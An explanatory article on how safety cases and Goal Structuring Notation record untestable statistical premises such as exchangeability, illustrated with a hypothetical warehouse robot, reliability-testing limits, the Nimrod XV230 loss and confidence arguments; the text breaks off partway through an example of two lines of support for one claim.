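# How safety cases record statistical assumptions that cannot be tested

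## What a safety case is, and why some statistical premises cannot be tested

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it before the system enters service, and a regulator or other reviewer uses it to decide whether the system may operate. "Assurance case" is the general term for arguments of this form, which can also support other properties, such as security.

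Safety rules used to prescribe methods. John Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) mentions the rule that builders should drill rivet holes, not punch them. Such rules come from past accidents, and they help less as systems become more novel. A safety case lets the developer choose the tests and analyses, but the developer must explain why those results are enough.

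A safety case is built from claims, which are true-or-false statements that its argument sets out to support. The top claim might be "this robot will not injure anyone in this warehouse". Narrower claims support it, and the lowest of them rest directly on evidence such as test records and measurements. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rushby distinguishes evidential steps from reasoning steps. In an evidential step, a reviewer decides whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as settled. In a reasoning step, several narrower claims together support a broader one. Rushby wants reasoning steps to be deductive, so that the broader claim must be true if the narrower ones are. He admits that this proposal is radical, since in ordinary practice these steps only make the broader claim likely.

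A premise is any statement on which the argument for a claim depends, and an assumption is a premise that the writers take as true without further support. Rushby's example is an aircraft component that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. To conclude that the component is safe, they must also assume that there are no other modes. He finds little logical difference between such an assumption and any other supporting statement, because the argument fails if any of them is false, however well tested the others are.

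Many of these premises are statistical, meaning that they concern how often something happens or how data from one period relate to events in another.

### A warehouse robot and its error bound

As an invented example, a robot carries boxes around a warehouse. It plans its movements with a learned world model, which is fitted to data and predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's actions. After each run, the engineers compute a score, which is the largest distance at any moment of the run between the robot's predicted position and its actual position. They set aside 999 recorded runs, called calibration runs, that were not used in training. From these they want a bound on the next run's score, to compare with the clearance in the aisles. They will accept a 0.01 probability, called the permitted miss rate, that the next run's score exceeds the bound.

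Their bound is the 990th smallest of the 999 scores. The reason takes four steps:

1. Put the next run's score in with the 999 calibration scores and sort all 1,000 from smallest to largest. Suppose for now that no two are equal.
2. Assume that every ordering of the 1,000 runs is equally probable. The next run's score is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places.
3. The next score is below the 990th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first 990 places. In place 990 it has 989 calibration scores below it, and the bound lies just above. In place 991 it has passed the bound.
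4. The probability of landing in the first 990 places is 990/1,000, or 0.99. Ties can only raise it.

In general, for N calibration runs and a permitted miss rate ε, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. If k exceeds N, there is no bound, which happens with fewer than 99 runs when ε is 0.01. This method is a form of conformal prediction.

The four steps work however good or bad the world model is. A poor model has large errors and so gets a large bound, but the 0.99 still holds. It does depend on the condition in step 2, which is called exchangeability. A set of observations, past and future, is exchangeable if it would be equally probable in any order. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes this as slightly weaker than the usual assumption that observations are independent and come from one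 distribution. For example, if 1,000 fixed scores are shuffled and dealt one by one, every order is equally likely, but the draws are not independent because a dealt score cannot come up again. In the warehouse, worn wheels would break exchangeability because larger errors would then tend to come late in the sequence.

The figure of 0.99 is also an average, and safety cases can easily misstate it. It averages over both the next run and the draw of the 999 calibration runs. Once the engineers have a particular set of 999, the bound is a fixed number, and its true miss rate may be higher or lower than 0.01. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution, a standard calculation puts the true miss rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine in ten calibration sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee for a fixed calibration set needs two parameters, one for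 the miss rate and one for the chance of an unlucky set. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on rules for intervening in the runs of AI agents, notes that exchangeability alone does not generally provide even this two-parameter guarantee. In the example of the shuffled scores, the first 999 scores determine the last one, so once they are known the chance of a miss is either 0 or 1, and 0.01 is correct only as an average across many shuffles.

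Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the same mathematics to an aircraft in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. Their monitor warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration gets too large, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe flights that get no timely warning. They calibrated the monitor on 50 simulated unsafe flights, repeated this for 10 datasets and tested on 500 further simulated flights. The observed miss rate stayed below the permitted one. In the simulation, exchangeability holds by construction because one program draws the aircraft's parameters for both calibration and test. For a real aircraft, Feldman and colleagues treat the true parameters as one more draw from the same distribution, a premise that no number of simulated flights can test.

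### Runs that have not happened

The premise about the robot covers 1,000 runs, but only 999 have happened. Two warehouses could have identical histories up to tonight, and a contractor could then lay a new floor in one of them before the morning shift. Any test on the 999 recorded runs must give the same result in both warehouses, so no such test can distinguish the one where the premise is true from the one where it is false. Waiting would turn tomorrow's run into data, but the engineers need the safety case before the robot drives, and once that run is recorded, the premise concerns the following day's run.

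*Learn then Bet* points out that even if the observed trajectories and the next one are exchangeable, a longer sequence may not be. For example, one red card and one black card dealt in random order are exchangeable. Adding a third red or black card cannot make an exchangeable sequence of three, because every two cards would then have to differ in colour, which is impossible with three cards and only two colours. A bound for run 1,000 therefore does not cover run 1,001 without a further premise.

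Reliability engineers faced this problem long before learned world models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described the statistical models that predict software failures as sophisticated extrapolation, which works only if the test inputs are representative of those in operation. They noted that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

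### Variables nobody recorded

Suppose the robot's log records position, speed and load, and the safety case includes the premise that the calibration runs covered the whole range of floor friction the robot will meet. Nobody measured friction, so no analysis of the log can show whether the premise is true. The engineers could fit a friction sensor next month, but it would provide data only for later runs, not for the existing 999, and it would not cover variables that nobody had thought of.

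Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about whole products. An engineer who trusts a new system because similar ones worked well is treating it as a member of a population, but the new system may have an important feature that nobody has seen before. They added that nobody knew how to characterise the stress that an environment puts on software, so there was no scale for comparing sites. The robot is a slightly easier case because the engineers record its position errors. If friction matters, it will show up in those errors, but only after the robot has driven on the slippery floor.

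### Failures too rare to observe

Some premises cannot be tested because nobody can collect enough of the right data, even though it could exist in principle. The usual example is civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at this low rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure over 30 years.

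If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To support the claim that λ is below one in a billion per hour at 95% confidence, engineers need a failure-free test long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t = 3.0/λ, or about 3 billion hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would need 34 years, without a single failure and, strictly, without a change to the software, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

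Two 1993 papers made this limit well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years with ten copies of the system on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini treated probability as degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should give only even odds on another t hours, so even odds on a billion more hours require a billion hours of success. If the target is a million hours and testing can cover only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe in the million before testing starts, and they insisted that such a strong prior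 belief needs a scientific foundation.

Conformal prediction does not avoid this problem. If the permitted miss rate is one in a billion, the rank formula gives no bound with fewer than 999,999,999 calibration runs.

Neither paper set a number beyond which testing is useless, although later writers often cite one. Littlewood and Strigini objected to that reading in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. How much anyone can claim, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and the evidence available for it. They also granted that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible, but the results are then open to doubt because the simulator, or the program that decides whether each simulated answer was right, may be wrong.

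Designers have tried to get past the limit by building the same function several times. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong with a probability of one in a million. If their failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3 in a trillion. Nobody measured that figure, which follows entirely from the premise of independence. Butler and Finelli asked what it would take to check that premise. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and, contrary to the premise, two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, so the engineers would conclude that the programs are independent and estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

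### Premises that a test can refute and never confirm

Butler and Finelli recount an experiment at more modest levels of reliability, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. For extremely reliable software, Butler and Finelli write, "negative results are possible, but never positive results", so no experiment can confirm independence.

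Tests of exchangeability are lopsided in the same way, and how they work shows why. After each run the engineers compute a p-value, which is the share of runs so far, including the new one, whose score is at least as large as the new score. If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The engineers bet against this pattern. They start with one unit of imaginary money and after each run multiply it by, for instance, 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by five, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the runs are exchangeable, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair and, by Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Reaching 100 therefore rejects exchangeability at the 1% level, as *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift*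 (2024) explains. The running total is called a conformal test martingale.

A large total is good evidence that exchangeability has failed. It does not establish drift, meaning a change in conditions over time, though people often conclude that it does. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that forecast 96 time steps ahead and issue a new forecast at every step, so two consecutive forecasts are scored against outcomes that share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulated stream where nothing changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59 in 60. Engineers who cut one long warehouse log into overlapping runs would risk mistaking overlap for drift in the same way. Rejecting exchangeability is also a poor guide to harm. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), two standard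 tests detected a shift in every prediction task on business data spanning the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they could not distinguish the tasks in which the error bounds had collapsed from those in which they had held.

A small total proves much less than a large one. According to *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), tests of this kind lose money when the observations are exchangeable, but also when they are not and the engineers have bet on the wrong kind of change. The validity results that Vovk reviews in *Testing randomness* (2019) limit false alarms but not missed changes.

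In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry constructed a change that betting on p-values cannot detect. He drew 10,000 pairs of numbers (x, y) with averages of 0 and a correlation of one half, and then 10,000 more with shifted averages. When both averages moved to 2, the bettor's money passed 10^255. When the averages moved to 20 and 10, a far larger change, the money kept shrinking. His score depends only on how far y lies from the value predicted from x. Raising x by 20 raises that prediction by exactly 10, which matches the shift in y, so no bet on those p-values could have found the change. Error bounds computed from that score also stay valid. In the warehouse, a change that doesn't affect position errors therefore doesn't affect the error bound either. Heavier boxes might be such a change, but they would still lengthen the robot's braking distance, which another part of the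 safety case may depend on.

A change can also go unnoticed when a model keeps learning. Han and colleagues found that a forecaster that corrects itself using its recent errors adapts to a lasting change within one forecast length, after which its errors look normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high and would have allowed the change to be detected later.

Non-rejection still provides some evidence. If a test would almost certainly have detected a doubling of the position error, and it detected no change, the engineers have decent grounds to believe that the error had not doubled by yesterday. They can record this in the safety case, along with the size of change that the test could detect. But the premise they need is about a future period, which the test result does not cover.

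### What a premise can rest on

Because so many premises cannot be tested, a safety case also has to rely on other support. A premise's ground is the support behind it. The ground can be a test, domain knowledge (established science, engineering limits or the experience of experts), or argument alone, which is a reason backed by neither data nor established knowledge.

The premise that failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli examined, has rested on each of these grounds. For programs that fail fairly often, it rests on a test, which Knight and Leveson's programs did not pass. For duplicate hardware, it rests on domain knowledge. If the units have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding, there is good physical reason to think that a fault in one will not make the other fail. Butler and Finelli call this assumption reasonable, but neither provable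 nor testable. For highly reliable programs from separate teams, it rests on argument alone, the hope that different people make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli did not think this strong enough to serve as an axiom, because programming errors come from human reasoning, and no physical law makes one team's errors independent of another's.

A premise can be untestable and still well founded, so reviewers who know only that it is untestable have learned little about how far to trust it. The robot's exchangeability premise has several kinds of support. Tests on the recorded scores support the part about the past. Domain knowledge supports some of the part about the future, since a maintenance schedule keeps the wheels and floor within known limits. Only argument supports the claim that nothing else important will change by the next run.

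## Before 2012: from an assumption box to a separate confidence argument

GSN gives engineers a place in the safety case to record the robot's exchangeability premise. The idea behind its layout goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who broke everyday arguments into parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the data is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, which links the data to the claim. The backing is the nationality law behind that rule. A qualifier, the word "presumably", gives the strength of the conclusion, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

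The argument for the robot's error bound has the same form. The data are the 999 calibration scores, the claim is that the next score will stay below the bound, and the warrant is the ranking rule. The qualifier is "with probability 0.99", and the rebuttal is "unless the runs are not exchangeable".

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work heavily influenced its early development, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The notation has six basic elements.

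| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The robot will not hit the shelves |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How narrower goals support a broader one | Argue over position error and braking distance |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Scores of the 999 calibration runs |
| Context | Rounded box | Background information, or a reference to it | Floor plan of the warehouse |
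| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement without support | The calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice in the argument | Company rules permit a miss rate of 0.01 |

Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications.

Most of Toulmin's parts have a rough counterpart among the six elements. A goal is a claim, a solution refers to data, a strategy describes something like a warrant, and a justification can supply backing. None of the elements corresponds to the qualifier. A goal may include a probability, such as the chance that a hazard occurs less than once in a million years, but that number describes the system, not the strength of the argument.

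None of them is a rebuttal either, and the Club added symbols for challenges only in 2021. The closest is the assumption, which states a rebuttal in reverse, so "unless somebody missed a hazard" becomes "all hazards have been identified". The information is the same, but the assumption no longer shows readers how the claim could fail, only that the writers expect it not to.

### How much one box can carry

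The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". No arrow of support may start from an assumption, so engineers cannot attach evidence beneath one. By contrast, an undeveloped goal, which GSN marks with a hollow diamond, is an ordinary claim whose supporting argument the writers have left out but can add later. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a related standard, also separates assumed claims from claims that need more support, and has another label for claims that the writers declare to be axioms.

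An assumption applies to the whole argument below the element it is attached to, and the writers need not repeat it. Someone reviewing one page of a long safety case may therefore rely on an assumption that appears only on another page.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. The top goal is that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy is to argue over all hazards, and the two goals below it are that Hazard 1 and Hazard 2 are under control. The assumption beside the strategy is "All hazards are completely and correctly identified".

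Without that assumption, the diagram supports only the claim that two particular hazards are under control. "Completely" has to cover unanalysed parts, combinations of faults, unplanned uses and wear that starts after years of service. "Correctly" means that the analysts got the causes and severity of each listed hazard right. No search for hazards, however long, could prove the assumption true, although a single accident could disprove it.

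The example diagram in version 2 of the GSN standard covers a control system with three hazards. The designers have eliminated one, and the other two have probabilities below one in a million and one in a thousand per year. The total is about 0.001 per year, on the assumption that all hazards have been identified. If the analysts had missed a fourth hazard that occurs once in 100 years, the true total would be about 0.011, eleven times as high, even though every statement about the three listed hazards would still be true.

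### The Nimrod safety case

Reviewers can challenge an assumption more easily when it is written in a box than when nobody writes it down. An unwritten belief contributed to a failed safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case which concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

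The review's executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, reports that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

That belief is a weak statistical premise. If the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, at a constant rate, the calculation used for civil aircraft would let engineers claim with 95% confidence only that such fires happen less than once in ten years. There was also good reason to doubt that the rate was constant. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recounted that the aircraft were ageing, that their retirement date kept moving back, and that the air force had used them heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. XV230 had just refuelled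 in the air when the fire started, and flights from the 1980s were poor evidence about that flight. Earlier flights had also provided warnings, since the fleet had a history of fuel leaks that people had come to accept as normal.

The written analysis was poor as well. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave says the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. According to Army Technology, Baber, who led the Ministry of Defence's project team, said the analysis should have graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft higher than "improbable". The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system there. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write it, and few knew it existed.

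Somebody had recorded the open hazards, but the people responsible still signed off the safety case as complete during a slide presentation. An assumption box can fail in the same way if nobody has to act on the assumptions in it.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because writers start from the top goal, that the system is safe, and then look for support for it. He agreed with Tim Kelly, a GSN specialist at York and one of Hawkins's co-authors, who had written that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, but that the challenger is too often missing.

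### Why Hawkins and colleagues split the argument in two

Hawkins and colleagues cited the Nimrod review for many of the problems they hoped to solve. They thought ordinary safety cases mixed two arguments. One explains how the designers have controlled each hazard, and the other explains why anybody should believe the first. When both share a diagram, writers tend to include anything that might be relevant to safety. The diagram then becomes so large that reviewers overlook its weak points and writers don't notice when a necessary part is missing.

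Their remedy was to write two linked arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a place in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. In the warehouse, "the brakes stop a loaded robot within 40 centimetres" would go in the safety argument, and "the testers followed the brake test procedure" in the confidence argument.

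The confidence argument deals with assurance deficits, which Hawkins and colleagues define as any gaps in knowledge that prevent total confidence. Software testing has many such gaps. The test cases may not capture the safety requirements or may leave parts of the program unexercised. The procedure that decides whether an answer is right may be faulty. The testers may have departed from the plan or tested the wrong version, and something may have corrupted the results before analysis.

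Each deficit also points to a place where evidence against the safety argument might exist. Suppose the argument includes the claim that a program always returns a value, but nobody has checked the source code for infinite loops. The missing check is a deficit, and the engineers should ask how likely it is that the check would find such a loop.

To connect the two arguments, Hawkins and colleagues put a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a link in the safety argument. Each square stands for something that the safety argument takes for granted at that link:

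- **Inference:** the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one.
- **Context:** a piece of background information, or an assumption, is right for this part of the argument.
- **Solution:** the evidence is enough to support the claim above it.

At each square, the confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true, that the writers have identified the remaining assurance deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern.

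Under the published template, the writers must show that a remaining deficit in an inference is acceptable by arguing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument would still hold if it did, or both. For context and solutions, they must also consider separately whether each item is trustworthy (free from flaws) and whether it is appropriate for its use. An accurate brake test on a dry floor is trustworthy, but it is not appropriate evidence about braking on a wet one.

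If a deficit is too large, the engineers can change the design, limit how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. The first two change the system or its use as well as the document. For the Nimrod, adding a fire suppression system would have been a design change.

Hawkins and colleagues reported that early use of the method made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They described this as preliminary experience and gave no measurements.

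### The insulin pump

The method's example is a safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to argue that five hazards are controlled: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The context consists of the design documents, the list of credible hazards, a description of the patients and the places where they use the pump, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The argument has five assurance claim points, one for each of the four items of context and one for the inference from controlled hazards to a safe pump.

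Hawkins and colleagues consider how a pump's design documents might fail to describe the real pump. The word processor might have corrupted the file. They answer that nobody has reported such faults in the field, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the documents. Somebody might also have referred to the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump. On alteration, they answer that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect a change and raise an alarm.

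The lack of reports is weak evidence because patients who alter their pumps have a reason to keep quiet about it. The claim about the pump's checks is stronger because engineers can test it by altering a pump and seeing whether the alarm sounds.

The assurance claim points for the hazard list and the places of use are harder. Hawkins and colleagues note that a missing hazard, or use in an unexpected environment, might invalidate the safety claim, but they do not develop a confidence argument for either point. Both points are closer to the robot's premise than the word processor is, because they depend on things the engineers may never have seen.

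In a more detailed part of the example, some lists are easier to complete. One strategy divides insulin deliveries into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Logic guarantees that every delivery belongs to one of these groups, although the writers still have to decide which group contains a delivery that an attacker triggers over Bluetooth. Another strategy goes through the pump's delivery modes: a steady background dose, extra doses for meals and corrections, and the priming of the pump. Engineers can check that list against the design, but they have nothing similar to check the list of all credible hazards against. The claim that a list is complete can therefore rest on logic, on inspection or on little more than the analysts' imagination, and a plain assumption box does not show which.

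### Assurance claim points in GSN version 3

In May 2021 the Safety-Critical Systems Club added assurance claim points to GSN. Each point is a black square with a label that leads the reader to its confidence argument, which may be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a separate set of diagrams. Engineers can place a square on any link, including the link to an assumption. They can also place one directly on an element that refers to a document or another artefact. This separates two questions that Hawkins and colleagues had asked together. In the Club's version of the pump example, a square on the link concerns whether the design documents are appropriate, and a square on the context element concerns whether they are trustworthy.

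It is less clear whether a square may sit directly on an assumption. The Club's slides on the changes, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), list assumptions among the elements that can have a square. The standard itself mentions only elements that refer to an artefact, and gives solutions and context as examples. An engineer who wants to follow both documents can put the square on the link to the assumption.

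Version 3 still defines an assumption as an unsubstantiated statement, which seems odd if an assumption can now have an argument behind it. The definition still holds if the assumption is unsupported in the safety argument and the reasons for believing it are in the confidence argument. In a safety case that uses the extension consistently, an assumption without a square is then one that the writers have given no reasons for believing.

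### The robot's premise, recorded in two ways

Suppose the robot's error bound came out at 12 centimetres and the aisles leave 30 centimetres of clearance. In basic GSN, the relevant part of the safety case might read:

- **Goal:** the probability that the next run's position error exceeds 12 centimetres is at most 0.01, averaged over possible calibration sets.
- **Strategy:** rank the next run's score among the calibration scores.
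- **Solution:** the scores of the 999 calibration runs (attached to a goal below the strategy, that the engineers computed the bound correctly from these scores).
- **Assumption:** the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable.

A reviewer learns from this that the bound depends on exchangeability, but not whether the engineers tested the recorded runs, whether anybody inspects the wheels, or what would happen to the shelves if the assumption were false.

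The engineers now put an assurance claim point on the link to the assumption and write a confidence argument. Its grounds are the test on the recorded scores, which detected no change, and the maintenance schedule for the wheels and floor. To find the remaining deficits, they ask each other, warehouse staff and mechanics what could change between the calibration runs and the next run. They record three deficits.

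| Assurance deficit | Is counter-evidence likely? | Effect on the safety argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and floor wear gradually | Yes, some wear is certain | Small: in a trial, the most worn wheels that the schedule permits increased errors by half | Accept |
| A contractor lays a new floor | Yes, at some point | Unknown, possibly large | Park the robot after floor work until the engineers have calibrated it again |
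| Something changes that nobody thought of | Unknown | Small if errors grow by a factor of 2.5 or less, otherwise large | Accept, on argument alone |

The factor of 2.5 is the 30-centimetre clearance divided by the 12-centimetre bound. If a change multiplies the next run's error by at most 2.5, the error can exceed the clearance only in a run where it would have exceeded the bound without the change. The probability of that is still at most 0.01. With the most worn wheels, the bound rises to 18 centimetres, well inside the clearance.

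Writing the confidence argument has also shown that the assumption in the box is false, because some wheel wear is certain and the runs are therefore not exactly exchangeable. The engineers can replace it with the weaker assumption that the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5. The goal must then change from an error below 12 centimetres to an error below 30 centimetres. No test can confirm the new assumption either, but wheel wear does not make it false, and the engineers can use trials and physical limits to support parts of it.

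### Does the confidence argument only move the problem?

The confidence argument needs assumptions of its own. The robot's engineers assume that their trial used wheels as worn as the schedule permits, that somebody will tell them about floor work, and that their discussions with staff uncovered every important deficit. Like "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", the last assumption is a claim that a list is complete. Every confidence argument contains such a claim, because Hawkins and colleagues require it to show that its writers have identified the assurance deficits.

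If every such claim needed its own confidence argument, the work would never end. For the top diagram of the insulin pump, the published templates give three claims for the inference and six for each of the four items of context, or 27 in all. Justifying each with three more claims would add 81, and the writers would still have reached only the second level. A safety case of that size would be open to Haddon-Cave's complaint about documents too long for anybody to use.

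Hawkins and colleagues offer three practical rules for limiting work on confidence arguments. Writers can stop adding grounds when no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence favours the assertion. They can tolerate a deficit when the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the risk it creates. In a large safety case, they can write confidence arguments only for the assertions that matter most to reducing risk. These rules depend on judgement, and people who already believe that an aircraft is "safe anyway" will probably stop early.

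The objection is correct that a confidence argument cannot remove every assumption, but neither can any other argument. A fairer test is whether the assumptions it ends with are easier to check, or less damaging if false, than the one it started with. Some of the robot's are easier to check, since a mechanic can measure the wheels used in the trial and a manager can check whether the contractor's work orders reach the engineers. The assumption that nothing unforeseen will increase errors more than 2.5 times is as untestable as exchangeability, but it covers fewer ways to fail. By the same test, the word-processor argument for the insulin pump achieves much less, because tests of the finished pump would reveal most errors in the documents anyway.

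Several of the new assumptions may also fail together. If the mechanics skip an inspection, the limits on wheel wear and floor wear both become doubtful, as does any claim about the brakes that relies on the same schedule. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend an overall confidence argument that checks whether separate lines of support share a deficit, which a reviewer could miss by examining assurance claim points one at a time.

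The method also provides no scale for confidence. Two reviewers could agree on every entry in the robot's table yet disagree about whether the remaining doubt is "acceptably low". Hawkins and colleagues thought that confidence could in principle be expressed as the probability that a claim is true, but that engineers first had to reason in words about where their uncertainty came from. They left quantifying confidence to anyone who expected to benefit from it.

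## 2007 to 2026: assigning a probability to an assumption

Hawkins and colleagues left numbers out of their confidence arguments, but other researchers had already started including them. The robot's engineers could write a probability next to their assumption. For example, they might be 95% sure that the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5.

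The 95% is a subjective probability, meaning it measures how strongly somebody believes the assumption. A person with this degree of belief would think it fair to take a bet that wins one unit if the assumption is true and loses 19 if it is false. The 0.01 miss rate, by contrast, follows from the ranking rule, so any team that accepted the assumption would get the same rate. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, assign such beliefs to a single "expert", who might be a regulator or anyone else who has to decide whether to accept the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, would prefer several assessors to agree on the number.

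Two careful people can look at the same warehouse and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 to the same assumption, and no test on the recorded runs will show which is better. So a safety case that uses such a probability should also record who chose it and how.

### Combining a guarantee with doubt about its assumption

Let A be the assumption, and let "failure" mean that the next run's position error exceeds the 30-centimetre clearance. The engineers have a guarantee that the failure probability is at most e if A is true, and they know nothing about failures if A is false.

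1. A is either true or false, so P(failure) = P(A) × P(failure if A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(failure if not A).
2. The guarantee limits P(failure if A) to e.
3. Nothing limits P(failure if not A), which could be as high as 1.
4. Therefore P(failure) ≤ P(A) × e + 1 − P(A).

With e at 0.01 and P(A) at 0.95, the bound is 0.0095 + 0.05 = 0.0595. More than four fifths of the bound comes from doubt about the assumption.

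| Belief in A | Bound if e = 0.01 | Bound if e = 0.0001 | Bound if e = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1090 | 0.1001 | 0.1000 |
| 0.95 | 0.0595 | 0.0501 | 0.0500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.999 | 0.0110 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

Doubt about A contributes more to the bound than the guarantee does once it exceeds e/(1 + e), which is just below e. This threshold is about 1% for an e of 0.01 and about one in a billion for an e of one in a billion. Collecting more data helps little. With at least 9,999 calibration runs, the engineers could lower the permitted miss rate to 0.0001, but at 95% belief in A the bound would only fall from 0.0595 to 0.0501.

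In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which an expert makes a claim about a failure probability without being certain of it. They thought this was normal, since people can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true.

The bound can mislead readers who treat it as a failure rate. Suppose A covers each of the next 100 runs. The engineers should expect at most one failure if A is true, but there could be 100 if it is false. Averaged over both cases, the expected number of failures is at most 5.95. The engineers still shouldn't expect to see about six, because doubt about a shared assumption doesn't average out over many runs the way random variation between runs does.

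The wording of the assumption also matters. Because wheels wear, a realistic probability for exact exchangeability would be close to 0, which would put the bound close to 1 however safe the robot is. The weaker assumption can reasonably get a high probability.

Engineers can also improve the third step. Bloomfield and Rushby give a version of the formula that replaces the 1 in the basic bound with an estimate of the risk if the safety argument is wrong. If the engineers could show that the robot would fail in at most one run in five even when A is false, the bound would drop from 0.0595 to 0.0195. No amount of calibration data could lower it that much. The engineers can partly test the one-in-five figure by wetting the floor or fitting worn wheels, but they can't test changes nobody has thought of.

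### Two lines of support for one claim

Another way to reduce doubt is to support the same claim with two different arguments. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested combining statistical testing with a logical proof that the software is correct. As with separately written programs, two arguments with different weaknesses may not both be wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood took up this idea in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, and Littlewood and Wright worked out an example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend directly on which and a table of probabilities for each.

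The claim in their example is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. It has two lines of support:

- **Testing:** the system passes 4,602 tests without a failure. This would give 99% confidence to somebody who started with no opinion and trusted the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right.
- **Verification:** somebody proves that the program meets its specification, which helps only if the specification is right.

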